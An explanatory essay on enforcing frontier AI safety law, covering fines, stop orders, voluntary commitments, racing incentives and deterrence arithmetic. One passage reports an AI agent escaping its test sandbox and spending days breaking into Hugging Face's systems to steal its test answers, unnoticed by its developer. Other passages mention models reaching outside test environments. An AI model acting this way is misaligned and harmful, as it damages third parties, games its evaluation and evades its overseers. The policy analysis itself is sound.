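# Enforcing AI safety rules and development pauses: fines, stop orders and sanctions on executives

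## The parts of an enforcement system for frontier AI

Enforcement of AI safety rules covers the ways a state makes the companies that build the most capable AI models obey requirements that are expensive or slow them down. Some requirements are light, such as publishing a safety plan. Heavier ones include testing a model for dangerous abilities before customers can use it and, in the most demanding proposals, temporarily halting development (a development pause). Most of the enforcement tools come from older fields of regulation, such as banking and drugs. They fit AI imperfectly because an AI company can make full use of its product internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists.

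### Developers and points of control

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out research tasks instead of doing one fixed job. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten such companies in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of the world's top developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI). At the end of 2025, each had access to computing capacity equal to an estimated 0.6 to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips.

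A statute has to define frontier AI more precisely than "most capable". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

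Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, though its training almost certainly stayed under the threshold of 10^26 operations. They would instead base the rules on some feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on research. California partly does this with a revenue test, but the test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. The objection probably matters most for small, efficient models, since Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models to pass any threshold set in 2025 within a few years.

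A state can intervene at three stages: training, internal use and release. Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters and, through them, its abilities. Internal use begins when the developer's staff start using the model, for instance to write the company's code or help design the next model. Release is when outsiders get access.

A model's release is easier to police than its internal use, because users, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine a released model. Internal use produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Safeguards are often weaker there too. Companies run versions that comply with any request, and may let them access private code and start training runs. Regulators can demand documents, but only about models and companies they already know to ask about. To address this,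 California and New York require large developers to file summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. Both states also require a review of safeguards as part of the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

A rule that applies only at release would miss harm done during a company's internal tests. A letter to OpenAI from fifteen state attorneys general describes such a case from July 2026 (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an agent (an AI system that acts by itself over many steps) built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. According to the letter, the agent escaped its test environment through a software flaw and spent days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to its test. OpenAI did not notice, and worked out that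 its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI. The letter is an accusation based on press reports and the two companies' published accounts.

Stepping in during training would come earlier still, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably arise then. An order against training would also disrupt a different part of the developer's business than an order against released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve users.

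### Five links, and one skipped test

Wherever the state steps in, enforcement needs five links:

- a rule precise enough to break
- a way to discover a breach
- proof of who is responsible
- a sanction
- a body with the power and the staff to impose it

Suppose a law requires developers to test, before releasing each new model, whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. One developer is a few weeks behind a competitor and releases its model without running the test.

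If the law says only that models must be safe, a company can answer that it judged its model safe by other means, and the case may end there. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. It recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and becoming more specific over time. California instead requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, a document that sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them.

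A dispute in February 2026 exposed the weakness of that arrangement. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated a high cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives or sabotages its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that the model could not, but conceded that it had no definitive test for this. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. Whoever is right, OpenAI had written the rule that bound it, and it set out its own interpretation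 in the safety report that accompanied the model.

Even if the rule is clear, people outside the company can't see that it skipped a test. SB 53 gives the public one way to find out, by requiring a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results at release. A company that skipped the test must either leave a gap in the summary or write something false, and a materially false statement is itself a breach. But the public and the state get only summaries, without the test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the statute for checking them. The bill once required independent audits from 2030, but a California Assembly committee analysis lists that requirement among the parts removed to address opponents' concerns. Detection therefore depends on insiders. The act forbids retaliation against employees who report a breach to the Attorney General,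 if their job is to assess or manage these risks. If no such employee speaks up, the skipped test probably never leads to a case.

To penalize a company for skipping a required test, the state has to show that the test did not take place and that the company had a duty to run it. Nearly all the evidence is on the company's own servers. This is why the attorneys general, in their letter about the Hugging Face intrusion, listed eleven categories of material for OpenAI to preserve and warned of court sanctions for destroying any of it. Intent can also matter. Under SB 53, a false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely thought last year's test covered this year's model might not be liable for misleading the public, but it could still be liable for breaking its own framework.

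Once a breach is proved, the law must provide a consequence, or the state can only publicize its finding. SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A civil penalty is paid to the state and does not require a criminal conviction.

Finally, somebody has to bring the claim. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project can complain but cannot sue. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An office can fail to pursue a provable breach because it has more urgent cases or because nobody on staff can read an evaluation log. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and urge states to build capacity quickly.

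### Kinds of sanction

Sanctions fall into four kinds. The most familiar kind requires the company to pay civil penalties, criminal fines or damages to victims. A state can also take away permission to act, by revoking a licence or ordering a model off the market. Exclusion from markets or contracts is milder in form, since the company can keep operating but loses a set of customers, often the government. The fourth kind targets individuals, such as a chief executive who faces a fine, a ban from office or prison. In the skipped-test example, the company could have to pay a penalty, withdraw the model or lose a government contract, or whoever approved the release could be taken to court.

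In American civil cases, the government usually has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, and it can win money or a court order. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, normally including proof of a guilty state of mind, and can lead to prison. The government can pursue both kinds of case at once. Florida's attorney general has filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged deception about ChatGPT's risks. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the state had earlier opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's possible part in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

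When an enforcement measure takes effect matters as much as what kind it is. A penalty comes after a breach, so it prevents one only if the company fears it enough beforehand. A stop order, a binding government order to suspend or withdraw a model or to halt its development, can take effect before any harm. So can licensing, which forbids a release until the state has approved it. A licensing law would keep the untested model in the example inside the company until an official had seen the test result, whereas under SB 53 the company can release the model and argue its case afterward. The drawback of prevention is that officials must judge a model quickly, and a mistaken refusal keeps a harmless product from people who would have used it.

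A demand to stop may not be legally binding. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. The threat of a lawsuit backed their request, but they would have needed a court order to make it binding.

### How often the links are present

Complete chains are rare, at least outside the United States and China, which build most frontier models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They excluded the United States and China because they wanted to know what places without a frontier developer had done. Between June and 30 July 2026, they read the original texts of 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and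 bills. They coded each relevant provision under four headings: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and serious incident reporting. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. A language model proposed many of the codings, and a researcher checked each one against the source.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models. Only one of these bodies, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and it can restrict or withdraw those models. Britain's AI Security Institute runs some of the most developed tests in the sample, but only on models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot compel changes to them. If the developer in the example had skipped a test in Britain, it would not have broken any binding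 rule.

The other links are also weak. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea (the paper's abstract counts only the EU one). Of 127 prohibitions, 56 percent don't specify who would notice a breach. The absolute bans do worse, with 27 of 39 specifying no means of detection. Schwab and colleagues treat incident reporting as a separate chain that fails if it lacks a recipient, a trigger, a deadline or a consequence. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions state both a deadline and a consequence.

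The researchers acknowledge that the EU's high coverage is partly an artefact, because they built their categories partly from the EU's own AI Act. This affects the finding about the AI Office less, since whether a body may order a withdrawal is a fact about its legal mandate. But the study records formal powers and leaves out staff and budgets, which make up half of the last link. Schwab and colleagues cite one assessment that the AI Office has too few resources for its mandate.

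Written law can also understate the pressure on companies to comply. Japan has no binding law in the sample, yet a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure comes through government purchasing. The researchers heard similar accounts from Chile and the United Arab Emirates. In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's nominally voluntary guidance risks its licence. The authority behind the guidance in the Japanese and Emirati cases already controlled something the company needed.

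## Whether voluntary safety commitments hold under commercial pressure

Most safety promises by American AI developers have had no authority like the Emirati central bank to enforce them. These voluntary commitments are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep, and governments have been collecting them from AI companies since 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out some advantages over law: companies can try different ways to meet a voluntary goal and don't have to build their safety work around legal risk. But a company may not keep its promise when a competitor is about to overtake it.

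### Why a promise might fail

A developer that tests its model fully for dangerous capabilities, and fixes what it finds, releases the model later than it could have. Some precautions pay for themselves, since customers don't want a model that leaks their data. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying more generally that "Safety is how trust is earned." But the argument that voluntary commitments will fail under commercial pressure still holds if some important precautions cost more than customers will pay for. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are a likely example, because an ordinary customer gets nothing from them.

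While one developer runs safety tests, its competitors can win customers and investors. In late September 2026, according to Basu, a leaked prospectus showed that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Sam Altman seems to take the pressure seriously, since he said OpenAI would delay its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

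Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often no monitoring. Customers could leave a company that broke its promise, but they would have to find out first.

Each developer knows the others are under the same commercial pressure, so it expects them to fall short of their commitments. If only one company keeps its commitments, it pays for the testing and also loses customers to its rivals. It therefore falls short too, even if its managers would prefer that every company took the time to test.

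In a simple example, two developers, A and B, have each promised to spend three months testing a new model before release. Each can keep the promise or rush. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps the promise | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by keeping it. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by keeping it. Rushing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both rush and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Assuring A that B will keep its word doesn't help, because A would still gain by rushing. Each company gains 1 by rushing whatever the other does, so an expected penalty (the penalty's size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) of more than 1 would make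 both keep the promise.

In the table, each developer chooses only once, but real developers release new models again and again. Suppose each keeps its promise as long as the other does, and rushes forever after the first breach. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the promise brings 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − *d*). Rushing now brings 4, then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more, so fairly patient developers could hold each other to a promise without state enforcement. But they would have to notice breaches, and a skipped internal test is hard to notice. A developer that thinks the next model will decide the race also has little reason to care about later rounds.

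The result also changes if each developer prefers to hold back as long as the other does, perhaps because its managers fear an accident that would hurt them too. Rushing while the other holds back is then worth 2 instead of 4.

| | B keeps the promise | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by copying B, so both keep the promise if they expect restraint, and both rush if they expect a rush. This is an assurance game. If A thinks B will keep the promise with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from rushing, so A should keep its promise when *p* is above one half. Restraint is harder to sustain with more competitors. Suppose one company rushing is enough to spoil restraint for the rest, and the companies decide independently. With five developers, A has to be about 84 percent sure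 that each of the other four will keep its promise. With ten, it has to be about 93 percent sure of each of the other nine.

The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, promises to hold back need a penalty for breaking them, while in the assurance game it may be enough that competitors can check on each other. What companies say doesn't reveal which game they are playing. A developer that means to rush has reason to say it would hold back if the others did, and one that prefers restraint will still rush if it doubts that its competitors will hold back. Company proposals to slow down together fit the assurance game, but they are weak evidence for it because they are easy to make.

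### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities, to share information about risks, to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

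To test whether companies kept the eight commitments, Wang and colleagues split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. They searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator they found enough evidence for. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

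OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3 percent, and the average was 53.3. Every company reported what its models could do, but such reports serve advertising as much as safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero and none getting full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for this as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in the body of the paper, but the higher figure is impossible given eleven zeros and no full marks.

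This pattern fits the pessimistic argument fairly well, because companies did best where publicity brings in customers and badly on expensive work that customers never see. But the low security scores could also reflect a lack of disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights carefully, say nothing about it and score zero. The scoring was lenient elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

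The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. If competition at the frontier were the main reason companies fall short of their commitments, these six should have done worst. But they may just have had more staff to write reports, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't train models. The study also has no baseline, so it can't show how much of this the companies would have done without the commitments.

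### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

The promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the Seoul text to those documents.

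The companies were due to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In November 2025, eight of the twenty companies still had no framework, including all three Chinese signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time for Paris and said it would finish the document within three months, by 10 May, but it did not publish a final version until August.

Reports on individual models also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. Both companies relied on their own interpretation of a promise, and nobody else had the authority to interpret it.

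A company can have a safety framework without being bound by it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the youth of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

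Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and there is little evidence on what they do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework. At the time, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

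### Promises that depend on competitors

Two changes to company frameworks tie safety promises directly to competition. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

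There is a sensible argument for such a clause, since strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm once anyone can get dangerous help from a competitor's model. But if several companies reason this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this can weaken standards collectively.

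Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment that had been in its framework since 2023 to pause the training of more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe, whatever its competitors did. Its main reason was that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, since the least careful companies would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model crosses a danger threshold, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry. It replaced the commitment with published safety goals and regular reports on risk.

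Anthropic's main reason is close to the last step of the pessimistic argument. It is also what a company in the assurance game would say once it stopped believing the others would hold back. Critics were not persuaded. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

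The value of the old promise depends on what it did. If it mainly restrained Anthropic, removing it matters only in cases where Anthropic would have paused, and nobody can say how likely that was. It may also have reassured competitors that at least one company would hold back, in which case removing it makes restraint less attractive for them as well.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The most recent promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House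 now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the executives agreed on the text.

Industry largely wrote the document itself. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came from Zuckerberg. He circulated a draft before the lunch and Huang gathered support for it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The effort followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached outside their test environments.

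Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
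- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The text leaves open making the measures law later, but it set no penalties and originally no dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and almost like a constitution. He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord is separate from the federal "voluntary framework" for government access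 to models before release, which Nolan (2026) covers in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks among its members. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

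The task force met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is worded more softly. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

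If the companies follow through, the accord would improve on most existing frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues found weakest on internal audit and independent oversight. An auditor with access to a company's servers could discover a skipped test that outsiders would miss. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the companies develop the standards themselves. In the assurance game, a developer holds back because it has good evidence that its competitors are doing so too, and a report seen only by a competitor's board does not provide that evidence. The accord also does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

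### Promises kept, and promises that became law

Companies also kept some of their promises. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators in the study of the White House commitments. For six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks. The eight companies that made audio or image models scored an average of 83.9 percent for labelling generated content. Twelve companies have published frameworks, compared with three leading developers before Seoul, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of the announcements to 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that its framework reserved for more dangerous models, although it had not established that the model needed them. The safeguards took effort and inconvenienced some customers at a time of heavy competition.

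Some promises have since gained legal force. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last only until regulations on the same issues took effect. Safety frameworks were voluntary until SB 53 made them binding on large developers. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that obliges them to give a framework to the AI Office. Voluntary promises probably made both laws easier to write. Stelling and colleagues observe that companies have trouble arguing that a measure is impractical when a competitor has already adopted it.

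A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks can't require more than the frameworks contain, and Stelling and colleagues found most of them vague. Voluntary promises can also delay legislation if politicians treat them as sufficient. Sacks's reaction to the accord suggests this could happen, although Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a beginning.

### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

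Other industries have tried to police themselves for much longer. The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. At first the association did not require outside inspections, and in practice it did not expel companies for ignoring the codes.

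*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with other chemical companies. After adjusting for the size and type of each plant, it found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, which suggests that some wanted the programme's good reputation without doing the work. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company it attracted. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this and found that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of non-members.

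Voluntary commitments held up better in the nuclear power industry. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), teams of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities inspected and graded each plant. INPO kept the reports confidential, but it showed the grades to the assembled chief executives every year, so the head of a badly run utility had to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also took the grades into account.

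Peer pressure from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's own safety body, had little effect on the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whom it criticised for years. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the board of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and the company's top executives soon left. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the next two decades, but the commission was also tightening its rules in that period, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

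The difference between the two programmes suggests that self-regulation can work when companies are inspected and face consequences for poor results. INPO's inspectors had access to the plants, and a bad grade cost a utility money and damaged its managers' reputations. The utilities also believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry, and INPO was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Responsible Care also had a similar disaster in its past, but in its first decade it had no such inspections or consequences.

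As in the nuclear industry, an incident at one AI developer can affect the others: incidents at three companies brought political pressure on all of them. But the two industries compete very differently. Most American utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but kept its customers. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks. INPO is therefore weaker evidence that self-regulation works under commercial pressure than its reputation suggests.

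Finance offers a closer comparison on this point because stockbrokers compete for customers. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects the six companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation and compares it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen argues that nobody will trust the companies if they alone define safety and decide who judges it. Nguyen says national security laboratories and civil society groups should help set the standards and be able to take rejected demands to a government overseer. FINRA has a legal foundation that the accord lacks. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI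 company that leaves the accord can continue doing business as before. Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether an AI version would need similar backing from the executive or Congress.

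## The size of the penalty and the chance of being caught

The threat of a fine or expulsion deters brokers from breaking the rules only if they stand to lose more than they gain, and the same is true of AI developers. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to make this comparison in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which treats a potential offender as someone deciding whether to take a bet.

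### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose a company would gain *G* by breaking a rule, say by releasing a model before it has finished the required tests. The state penalises it with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. A company that escapes keeps *G*, and one that doesn't ends up with *G* − *F*. On average, breaking the rule brings

(1 − *p*)*G* + *p*(*G* − *F*) = *G* − *pF*

so it pays whenever *G* is larger than *pF*, the expected penalty.

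Here *p* is the chance of having to pay, which is lower than the chance that somebody notices the breach. Someone has to discover it, and the state then has to bring a case and win. If each of these three steps succeeds 70 percent of the time, *p* is about 34 percent.

A state can keep the expected penalty the same by catching half as many offenders and doubling the fine. Since inspectors cost money and fines raise revenue, rare, large fines are better by Becker's reasoning, as long as offenders can pay them.

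A stop order takes away the gain instead of adding a cost. Let *s* be the share of the gain still to come when the order takes effect. A company that the state catches then loses *sG* as well as *F*, and breaking the rule pays only if

*G* > *p*(*F* + *sG*)

If the order comes after the company has already made most of its gain, *s* is close to zero and the order adds little. Even an immediate order doesn't deter by itself if it only cancels the gain, because breaking the rule then leaves the company no worse off if it is caught and better off if it isn't. The same is true of a court order to hand over illegal profits. To deter, a stop order has to take away profit the company could have earned lawfully, for instance by keeping the model off the market past the date when a properly tested version could have gone on sale.

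### An example using OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. That is roughly $137 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or about ten minutes of revenue. The maximum fine for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act is 3 percent of a year's revenue, which would be $1.5 billion.

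Assume that releasing a model early is worth $600 million to OpenAI. Nobody outside the company knows the real figure, but this would be a little over four days of revenue. The $1 million fine could not deter the early release even if it were certain. The $1.5 billion fine deters it only if *p* is above 0.4. If a stop order also took away half of the gain, *p* would have to be above one third. Without a stop order, the fine has to grow quickly as the chance of a penalty falls:

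| Chance of being penalised | Fine that cancels a $600 million gain | Share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| 20% | $3 billion | 6% |
| 10% | $6 billion | 12% |
| 5% | $12 billion | 24% |

Annualised revenue is only a stand-in for the turnover on which a regulator would base a fine. It is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that for a growing company, this is usually much higher than the year's actual revenue. The EU bases fines on turnover in the previous financial year, so a fine on a fast-growing company can be small relative to its current revenue. Trout cites OpenAI's own projection of $13 billion in revenue for 2025, and 3 percent of that is $390 million. A fine of that size would not outweigh a $600 million gain, even if OpenAI were certain to pay it.

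Delay weakens a fine further. If OpenAI paid the $1.5 billion four years after the breach, and discounted future money by 20 percent a year (another assumption), the fine would be equivalent to about $720 million at the time of the decision. It would then deter only if *p* were above 0.83.

Daily penalties partly solve this problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If the penalty ran from the day of the breach, it could reach $600 million after 30 days, and $1.8 billion if the breach stayed hidden for three months.

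### Why fines may not prevent a catastrophe

A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of having to pay for an accident loses force when the company couldn't pay for the full harm. Such a company is called judgment-proof. Suppose a precaution costing $500 million would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would save society $1 billion on average, so it is worth taking. But a company with only $20 billion to lose would save itself $200 million on average, so it would do better to skip the precaution.

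Trout assessed which AI companies are judgment-proof by asking whether each could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic could only if investors put in more money. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking valuations above $1 trillion, so they too now seem able to pay a $20 billion judgment. But the harm could exceed $20 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, so a company whose model helped someone start a comparable pandemic could pay for only a small part of the damage.

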